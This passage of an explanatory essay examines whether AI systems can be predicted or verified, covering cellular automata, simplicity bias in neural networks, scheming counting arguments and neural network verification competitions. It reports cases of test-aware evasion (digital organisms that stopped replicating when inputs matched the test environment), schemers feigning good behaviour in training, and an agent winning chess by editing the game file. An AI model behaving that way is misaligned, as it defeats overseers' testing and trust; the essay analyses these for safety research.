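Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways to make Wolfram's claim precise and finds that each rules out prediction only by an extreme standard. If "irreducible" means subject to the halting problem, it rules out only a single method that works for all cases. On Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, the guarantee holds only as n grows towards infinity. Others equate irreducibility with being NP-hard, which means belonging to a family of problems for which nobody knows a fast exact method. One such problem is finding the shortest round trip through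 100 towns, which would take 10^62 centuries even with every atom in the universe as a processor. But good approximations to such problems are often quick to find, and experimenters have used an amoeba to find some.

No real forecast is exact, certain and unlimited in range, so a system that can't be forecast that way may still be predictable. Forecasters grade predictions on a scale, such as the Brier score. For each forecast, this score adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, and the sums are then averaged over all the forecasts. For rain or no rain, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, two weather forecasters are each right on six days out of ten. The one who claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and the one who claims 90% scores 0.66. Somebody who said 50% every day would score 0.5, which is better than the overconfident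 forecaster.

If an AI system were irreducible, the only way to learn exactly what it does with a given input would be to run a copy of it first, somewhere harmless. This helps only if people know the input in advance and the copy behaves as the original would. The second condition failed for Ofria's organisms, which stopped replicating whenever their inputs matched the test environment.

### Prediction at a coarser scale

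The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how much of a complicated automaton's behaviour becomes predictable to someone who gives up the fine detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a way to translate each block into a single coarse cell. The translation P has to meet an exact condition. Running the original rule for N steps and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running some coarse rule for one step:

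P(f^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are any three neighbouring blocks, f^N is N steps of the original rule and g is the coarse rule. Anyone who cares only about the coarse cells can then run g and forget about f.

Rule 146, for example, makes patterns that look random. A cell turns black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only if its whole block was black. The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This is because, under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine, which is three full blocks. A wide black stretch therefore loses one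 cell from each end at every step, so we can predict that a stretch of 1,001 black cells will be down to three after 499 steps without simulating the rest of the row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including many that Wolfram believed to be irreducible. This count overstates how predictable the rules are, because some of the descriptions simplify very little. For Rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge only two of the 64 possible states of a six-cell block. With blocks of twelve cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 states, as they report in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, but the resulting automaton is still complicated.

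Rule 110 matters because it can carry out any computation, and when they wrote, it was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible. They found one drastic simplification of it, which they call trivial. The pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, because none of the 128 possible rows of seven cells produces it. If a coarse cell is black for that pattern and white for everything else, every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onwards.

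This result guarantees that a certain pattern will never appear, whatever the starting row, in a system that can run any program. It tells us very little about how Rule 110 behaves, but it is more interesting as a specification, because many safety requirements have the same form. It doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, since it answers one question about one rule. No general method can answer some other questions about Rule 110, such as whether a given starting row will ever produce a given pattern.

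Israeli and Goldenfeld also constructed an irreducible automaton that has a useful coarse description. Each cell has two parts, one that follows Rule 110 and one that follows the simple Rule 128. An observer who ignores the first part can easily predict the second. The example is artificial, but it shows that a system can be hard to predict in some respects and easy in others.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse description for 16 rules: 30, 45, 106, 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so the failures are not limited to rules that look complicated. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a much faster search to examine every translation between two elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new pairs, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16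 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale, so the blocks needed for Rule 30 may be too big to find by search.

For AI safety, the weak point of this work is that the researchers tried every translation they could and kept those that happened to work. People who worry about an AI system start instead with the distinction they care about, such as harmful or harmless, and that distinction may not be predictable.

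### The Rule 30 problems

Nobody has proved that Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example, is irreducible. In 2019 he offered prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram announces $30,000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*). The questions are whether the column never becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often on average, and whether computing its nth cell takes an effort of at least order n. The third comes closest to asking whether Rule 30 is irreducible. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the column does not become periodic within its first billion steps.

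Two papers from September 2026 still treat the questions as open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) contains a proof that the centre column cannot stay one colour for ever if the starting row has finitely many black cells. The proof has to use something specific to Rule 30, because the same claim is false for Rule 90, which makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours is. Under that rule, if the only black cells at the start are the two beside the centre, the centre stays white for ever, by symmetry. Erica Jen had already proved that at most one column of Rule 30 can ever become periodic from a row with finitely many black cells, but her result leaves open whether the centre column could be that one.

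The other paper, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), rules out small shortcuts of one kind. Such a shortcut would be a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and then outputs the colour of the nth cell. It would need only about log n steps. The paper uses the first 131,072 cells of the column to show that any such machine must have at least 8,191 states, though a larger one could still exist.

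More is known about random starting rows. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes a theorem that each cell is then black with probability exactly 1/2. Its proof uses a lemma that is false as stated, but the theorem is true because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect a given later cell always flips that later cell too. The starting rows therefore form pairs in which one row makes the later cell black and the other makes it white. This proves a statistical prediction about typical inputs to Rule 30, but it does not apply to the single black cell in Wolfram's questions, for which no one can yet prove the corresponding statement.

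### Agents smarter than their predictors

Yampolskiy's own proof is a short argument by contradiction. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. A person who could accurately predict all its decisions could make the same decisions.
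3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. So no person can accurately predict all its decisions.

A chess engine is a good test of the argument because engines have been better than people for decades. Someone with a printout of the engine's program and an enormous supply of paper could work out its next move by hand. They would predict the move exactly and still be a poor player. The person and the printout together would play as well as the engine, but the definition in the first premise compares the machine with a person alone. The argument therefore covers only unaided prediction, which nobody who builds safety-critical systems relies on.

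People can predict some of the engine's decisions unaided. If its king is in check and it has only one legal move, even a beginner can name that move. Yampolskiy allows for this, since his claim is about consistently predicting every action, and he accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between predictor and agent. This seems wrong, because a perfect player of noughts and crosses is rarely surprising, and a player that picks moves at random is harder to predict than a master.

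Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished between predicting actions and predicting outcomes in several blog posts in October 2008, including *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. Yampolskiy quotes him on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Suppose that an amateur can guess each of an engine's 40 moves with probability one half, which is generous. The chance of guessing all 40 is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, yet the engine will almost certainly beat the amateur. The random player's moves are even harder to guess, but the amateur would probably win. We can predict that the engine will win because we know its moves are chosen to win.

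Yampolskiy agrees with this part. He writes that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make but did know that it would try to win. He also cites an account of what some researchers call Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to this account, as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less sure of its exact actions and surer of their final result.

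Chess is a favourable case, though, because programmers wrote the goal into Deep Blue and the rules limit it to legal moves. When a search produces an AI system, its developers know what they rewarded but may not know what goal the system pursues. If they don't, predicting that it will achieve its goal tells them little about what it will do. Yampolskiy adds that there are endless ways to reach any goal and that most have bad side effects. An agent told to win at chess, with full access to the computer that runs the game, could win by editing the file that stores the position.

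### Exact actions, outcomes and limits

Some safety questions concern exact actions. An operator may want to know in advance what a model will reply to a particular customer, or whether a program it writes tomorrow will contain a particular flaw. For these, people usually have to run the system and inspect its output before anyone acts on it. They can judge an action without having predicted it, but they have to understand it, so a much smarter agent could defeat them by using a method that nobody recognises as dangerous.

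Other questions concern outcomes, such as whether an AI system will cure a disease or whether people could win a conflict with it. These can be easier to answer when the system is more intelligent, but a confident forecast that it will succeed is good news only if its goal is good.

A third group concerns limits, such as never sending data outside a certain network, never giving more than a certain dose, or always stopping when told to. The system's intelligence may hardly matter here. Some chess engines choose their moves from a list produced by a short, separate routine. A proof that the routine lists only legal moves covers every game such an engine plays, however brilliant or strange its choices. The routine is a small counterexample to a claim that Yampolskiy quotes from Gerwin Klein, an expert on software verification, that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected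 behaviour because nobody knows what it will do.

Such a limit protects people only from what it forbids. A drug pump with a verified maximum dose can still give the wrong dose below the maximum. A chatbot that can only produce text might persuade a reader to do something it cannot do itself. The better people understand a domain, the better they can list the dangerous routes. Yampolskiy cites a discussion of this problem that contrasts chemistry with human psychology. Chemistry is understood well enough that even a very smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, while human psychology has many unknown pathways, and past ways of exploiting it often surprised people.

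### Two impossibility claims from 2025

More recent papers claim to have other proofs that safe AI is impossible. In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Jasper Yao presents five "pillars of impossibility". The first is a theorem that the safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero, meaning that a randomly drawn setting has probability zero of being safe. The proof assumes that a small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe.

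That is true only of networks on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose a network outputs a number, any output above 1 is harmful, and all the parameters are zero, so the output is always 0. If the inputs are bounded, a small enough change to the parameters cannot push any output above 1. All the networks in some region around this one are therefore safe, and that region has positive measure. The theorem is meant to cover this network even though it is useless.

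Yao's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%, or about one in 270) had a probability of causing harm below the chosen threshold of 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but random draws should never have produced any such policies. At one in 270, safe policies would also not be rare for a search that was looking for them.

Another of Yao's theorems assumes that exactly one yes-or-no function of m binary inputs counts as safe, so the safe fraction of all such functions is 2^(−2^m), which is extremely small even for modest m. If safety meant only that the system must not answer "yes" to one particular input, half of all the functions would be safe.

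Another theorem concerns how hard verification is in the worst case. Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI system will seek out the situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but it doesn't show that developers must verify the hardest possible network, since they have some choice over which network they build.

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, goes further and argues that any network flexible enough to be useful must be full of catastrophic failures. The argument depends on how Yao defines "catastrophe". Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at edges, and Yao counts the edges as places where catastrophes occur. But an edge can be harmless. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. It has an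 edge at zero, where its slope changes, but its output rises gradually from 0 to 0.001 as the input does.

Yao also argues that a family of networks that can approximate every function can approximate catastrophic ones. The same family can approximate harmless functions, so its flexibility does not determine which kind training will produce. The paper's better evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that a person might not notice but that change a network's answer. Researchers have found this weakness in many kinds of network, but that does not prove that every useful network must have it.

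## Does training favour simple functions?

Training examples alone do not determine which function a network will learn. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that answers yes or no for every string of seven binary digits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2^128 possible rules. If developers train the network on the right answers for 64 of the strings, 2^64 rules (about 18 billion billion) still fit those answers. On average, these rules are right on half of the other 64 strings, the same as random guessing.

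A search that was equally likely to pick any of the rules that fit would therefore learn nothing about new strings. Trained networks often do much better, so something must favour some of these rules over others. One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a search to return functions with short descriptions more often than complex ones.

### Random programs and simple outputs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself is likely to print them. K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because adding a translator of fixed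 length lets a program in one language run in another.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't work because some may never halt, and no general method can identify which ones (the halting problem). Researchers therefore use an approximation, usually based on how much a standard compression method shrinks the string.

Suppose somebody writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. A program of length l then has probability 2^−l. The shortest program that outputs a string x has length K(x), so the probability of getting x is at least 2^−K(x). Leonid Levin proved that this probability is also at most a constant times 2^−K(x). A string with a 20-bit program therefore appears at least once in about a million tries on average, while one that needs 100 bits hardly ever appears.

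Few real systems run arbitrary programs, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for ordinary rules that turn inputs into outputs. If K̃(x) is the approximate complexity of an output x, the probability that a random input produces x is roughly at most

2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the system but not on x. To see why, imagine running the system on every input, counting how often each output appears, and giving the commonest outputs the shortest labels. An output with probability P then needs a label of only about log₂(1/P) bits. The label and a description of the system together pin down the output, so a common output of a simple system must itself be simple.

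One example from Dingle and colleagues is RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit, which folds into a shape that depends on the order of the units. There are about 10^33 chains of length 55 but only about 10^13 shapes. They estimated a at 0.32 and b at 3.2. A shape of complexity 40 can therefore have a probability of up to about 2^−16, or one in 65,536, while a shape of complexity 90 is limited to about 2^−32, or one in 4 billion.

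The formula gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so some simple outputs are rare. It also fails if the system is complicated. Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 binary digits by a grid of random 1s and −1s and replaced each result with 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise, much as a layer of a neural network might. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the outputs depended on the details of the grid.

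### Networks with random weights

To apply the idea to training, we can treat a network's weights as the input and the function it computes as the output. The smallest case is a single unit with two binary inputs and two random weights, drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Weights | Number of input pairs that give 1 | Probability |
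|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0 | 1/4 |
| opposite signs, negative sum | 1 | 1/4 |
| opposite signs, positive sum | 2 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 3 | 1/4 |

The unit always gives 0 for the pair (0, 0), which leaves eight conceivable rules. If each rule were equally likely, "always 0" would come up one time in eight, but random weights produce it one time in four. The gap widens quickly with more inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, with random weights and n inputs, the number of input strings that give 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. With seven inputs, random weights therefore produce "always 0" one time in 128, while an equal chance for every rule would produce it one time in 2^127.

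Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this bias explains why trained networks do well on new inputs. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and the seven-digit rules described above. They weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve, which makes this kind of network behave chaotically. For each width of the curve, they drew random weights 100 million times and recorded how complex the resulting functions were. They also started from 1,000 sets of random weights and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 strings until they made no errors on those strings. They then tested the networks on the other 64.

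The trained networks with the narrowest curve did well when the true rule was simple. Those with the widest curve did much worse on the same rules, although both groups had fitted the training examples perfectly. Neither group did well on very complex rules.

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. It failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to return a function of complexity 50 as one of complexity 100. If the probability falls only like 2^−0.8K, functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50.

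Mingard and colleagues then predicted how complex the functions found by training would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, the same as the probability that a system with failure rate ε passes m random tests. They multiplied this probability by the share of random networks at each level of complexity. The predictions captured the main trends in what training found. However, the calculation uses the right answer for every input, so developers who do not know those answers could not use it to check a system.

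Networks that classify photographs and handwritten digits also did worse on new images when the researchers weakened the bias in the same way, but these networks were too large for the full calculation.

### How much gradient descent adds

If simplicity bias comes from the network alone, guessing weights at random until the training examples fit should work about as well as gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared the two on networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each 1 or −1. Guessing would take far too long, so the paper estimated its result with a sampling method from statistical physics.

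After fitting 30 handwritten digits, a typical random network of the basic design classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 training digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank in most of the other comparisons, but was still 5 to 14 percentage points at 600 examples. In these small cases, the network's design thus explains much of what training produces, but gradient descent also contributes. Mingard and colleagues think that biases from gradient descent probably matter a great deal in large language models.

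It is also unclear what kind of simplicity networks favour. Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, wrote in an online discussion that it would be shocking if the bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) matched two-layer networks with discrete weights one-to-one with logical formulas such as "(A and not B) or (C and D)", which gives simplicity a clear meaning, since a simple function can be one with a short formula. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues more broadly that the common practice of keeping weights small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs.

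A preference for simplicity, by any measure, helps only if the truth is simple by that measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that every learning method relies on restrictive assumptions, and that people need to ask which data satisfy them.

### A simple rule learned from short examples

In one well-studied case, the bias led a network to generalise far beyond its training data. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to detect whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. The training strings had up to ten digits. The trained network was also correct on strings of up to 10,000 digits, although training had not penalised errors on these longer strings.

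To trace how this happened, the researchers drew a diagram with a node for each of the network's internal states and arrows showing which state follows when the network reads a 0 or a 1. Early in training, the diagram grew into a tree with a separate state for every string, which meant the network was memorising the examples. Then states began to merge. When two nearby states require the same future answers, gradient descent can sometimes reduce the error fastest by moving them together. Eventually, only finitely many states remained, and since every further digit led to one of them, the network could handle strings of any length.

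Merging required enough training data and small enough initial weights. Without both, the same network could fail on long strings. The diagram can show whether merging happened. If the diagram is finite and correct, it supports predictions about strings of any length, which tests on short strings alone could not.

### Complicated mechanisms that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Wolfram argues that trained networks contain no mechanism people could understand. His evidence comes from simplified models that he could draw in full, in which training usually finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results.

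One of them is a "rule array", a cellular automaton in which each cell at each step can use either of two rules. Rule 4 keeps a black cell black if both its neighbours are white and makes every other cell white. Under Rule 146, a lone black cell turns white and its neighbours turn black. Wolfram wanted an array in which a single black cell would start a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps. His program repeatedly switched the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

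The program easily found arrays that worked. A few were simple, but most produced irregular patterns that happened to die out at the right time, and different runs found very different arrays. A person could solve the problem by using Rule 4 everywhere, which keeps the black cell black, and switching to Rule 146 only at that cell on the step when the pattern should end. Wolfram notes that his search normally does not find this solution.

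In another experiment, Wolfram encoded a number as the position of a black cell and trained rule arrays to compute a simple step-shaped function. After 50,000 mutations, they nearly always computed it accurately, again with no visible mechanism. He then ran a trained array on every possible starting row, including rows with several black cells, which were absent from training. The most common result was an all-white row, which does not encode a number, followed by the two correct values of the function. Training therefore affected the array's output on unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably.

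These results are compatible with Mingard and colleagues' findings, which concern the complexity of functions, not of the mechanisms that compute them. Random weights often produce a simple function because very many settings of the weights compute it, and most of those settings may be untidy. Simplicity bias is therefore only a partial answer to Flint's argument that search produces tangled artefacts, since a tidy function can have a tangled mechanism. Wolfram's arrays do not show how often this happens in practice, because he changed them by random mutation, not gradient descent, and because a mechanism may exist even if nobody can see it in a picture.

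### Different mechanisms for the same task

Researchers have found trained networks that compute the same simple function in different but understandable ways. One example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 7 makes 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small networks trained to add on a clock with 59 numbers used two main methods, both of which place the numbers around a circle.

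- The "clock" method adds angles. The network multiplies the coordinates of the two points and combines the products using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which gives the position of the sum.
- The "pizza" method uses the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3, 0 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

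Small changes to the training set-up determined which method a network learned, and some networks used several methods at once. The outputs were the same, but predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong first requires knowing its method. A pizza network is most likely to make errors when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circles that still work.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much trained networks vary, using 3,400 recurrent networks. They trained the networks on four tasks, such as holding a value in memory and comparing it with a later one, and stopped training each network when it reached a set level of performance. For each set-up, they took 50 networks with different random starting weights and compared their trained weights, how their internal activity changed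 over time, and their outputs on sequences twice as long as those in training.

Harder tasks made the networks' internal activity and their behaviour on long sequences more alike, but their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. Making networks rely less on their random starting features and learn more of their own made their internal activity more alike but their behaviour on long sequences more varied.

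Two networks with equal scores and similar internal activity can still behave differently outside the training range. The result for larger networks suggests that developers might learn something about one large network by studying another, but even the larger networks were tiny by current standards.

### When the program found is itself a search

A search can return a program that itself searches, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the standard account of this possibility, and describes a trained network that considers possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective contained in the network. Simplicity bias could favour such a network, because "try the options and keep the best" is much shorter to describe than a list of good responses to every situation.

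The danger is that the network's internal objective may match the intended one only on the training data. On new inputs, the network would then competently pursue a different objective. A system can fail this way without an internal search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right, and when the coin was elsewhere, it ignored the coin. "Go right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin", and both fit the training data equally well.

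Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that finding an objective inside a network would reveal what the network will do. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the system to choose a nonsensical plan that the second network mistakenly rates highly, such as cleaning the room forever and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital. If they are right, predicting what such a system will do requires knowing how its parts interact as well as what it maximises.

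Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that favouring simplicity could be dangerous in an idealised predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. A short program could simulate a whole universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that somebody is using their universe's output to make predictions. They could then supply correct predictions until people relied on the predictor, and wrong ones when that served the beings' own goals. Such a program might be shorter than one that would keep predicting correctly, so it could carry more weight even though both had made the same predictions so far.

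No real computer can run this predictor, which considers programs regardless of how long they take. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, too little to simulate a universe. Even so, the argument shows that a perfect record and a short description do not guarantee good behaviour on the next input.

### Counting arguments about goals

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers a counting argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training because doing so will help them gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas a system that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. There are thus "more" schemers that score well in training, and the argument concludes that training is likely to produce one unless something favours the other systems.

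Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. They cite a network trained to add four-digit numbers, which saw 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each of the other answers could be any of 19,999 numbers, so nearly all functions that fit the training examples are useless on the rest. The network learned to add anyway. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but do no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks are often close to those of good ones.

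Hubinger answered that a sound argument has to count programs rather than functions. If all programs are 100 bits long and a function needs only 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs compute it. Only 2^10 programs compute a function that needs 90 bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions, and it correctly predicts that networks generalise. Another reader applied this to goals. Suppose a program reads whatever goal is stored in a certain place and works out how to achieve it. Specifying "be helpful" as the goal takes extra bits, but using random leftover data as the goal takes none.

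That reply assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope think this unlikely, because a network that can pursue any goal has to store knowledge that is useless for its actual goal. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. The second argument is weak because adversarial examples show that tiny changes to an input can sharply change a network's output.

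*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) traces the dispute to an old puzzle about drawing a "random" line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. Similarly, the share of AI systems with dangerous goals depends on how one samples the systems. One critic replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any sampling method that did not build them in. The author countered that, of the possible DNA sequences that yield an animal as clever as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would give it legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs.

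The relevant count is over the networks that a particular training process returns, and nobody can yet calculate it for a large network. Belrose and Pope estimate the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming won't occur. The success of trained networks on new test data is not evidence either, since a schemer would also behave well on those tests. Distinguishing a schemer from a network that isn't scheming requires a test that the system cannot recognise as one, or knowledge of how it works inside.

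## How hard is it to verify or explain a network of a given size?

Inspecting a network or proving something about it takes computing time, and a method that is certain to succeed may take too long to be useful. Rice's theorem does not apply to a classifier for small greyscale images, but the classifier still has far too many possible inputs to run it on all of them. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model may have to try every text up to the permitted length, because the last untried text could be the exception.

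A verifier that reads the weights can sometimes rule out a huge number of inputs at once, as in the proofs about adding machines, which used the machines' rule tables. Computer scientists have worked out how much reading the weights helps with neural networks in the worst case.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

Nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through 100 towns. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

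One of these problems is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. It has a list of variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices.

Anyone can turn such a puzzle into a neural network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write ReLU for the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit for the clause above computes

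ReLU(z − x − y).

The clause is false only when x and y are 0 and z is 1, and the unit then outputs 1. For the other seven combinations, z − x − y is zero or negative, so the unit outputs 0. Other clauses need only different signs and a constant. For example, "x or y or z" becomes ReLU(1 − x − y − z). The network adds up the outputs of all these units, so its output equals the number of false clauses and is zero exactly when the puzzle is solved.

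This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network normally accepts anything in between. Setting every input to ½ would make every clause unit output 0, even for a puzzle with no solution. The network therefore needs a second output, to which each variable x contributes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the second output is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

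Suppose the specification is that no input makes both outputs zero. The network meets it exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always right and always fast could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, so verification is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer here has one unit per clause and two per variable. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced gadgets of this kind in 2017.

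A single bad input proves that a network breaks its specification, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. When a network does meet its specification, there may be no comparably short proof.

### Bounding each layer and splitting into cases

Most verifiers start by looking for a bad input, often by gradient descent on the input instead of the weights. If they find none, they try to prove that none exists.

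Suppose the inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, the network computes ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The verifier computes bounds one layer at a time. Since x − y and y − x both lie between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the specification. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both positive, but bounding each unit separately doesn't account for this.

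The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, the first unit passes on x − y and the other gives 0, so the output is at most 1. If x is less than y, the units swap roles and the output is again at most 1. The specification therefore always holds.

Loose bounds can stop a verifier from proving a true statement, but they cannot make it prove a false one unless the software has a bug. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are so loose, but that they work well in practice. Verifiers can tighten the bounds by tracking how quantities depend on one another. A zonotope, for example, writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x is between 0 and 1, plain bounds put x − x between −1 and 1, while a zonotope gives exactly 0. *Differential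 Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes as a good compromise between speed and precision.

A verifier needs to split a unit into two cases only if the bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative. Researchers call these units unstable and the rest stable. Thirty unstable units can produce up to 2^30 cases, or about a billion, so a verifier's success depends heavily on whether it can settle most of them in large groups.

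### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Developers of verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of about 2 minutes 20 seconds on a single rented machine.

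The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%). It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The following table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Specification | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
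| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | advice obeys a rule over a range of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | label survives changes to between one and all of the pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | label survives small changes to the picture | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
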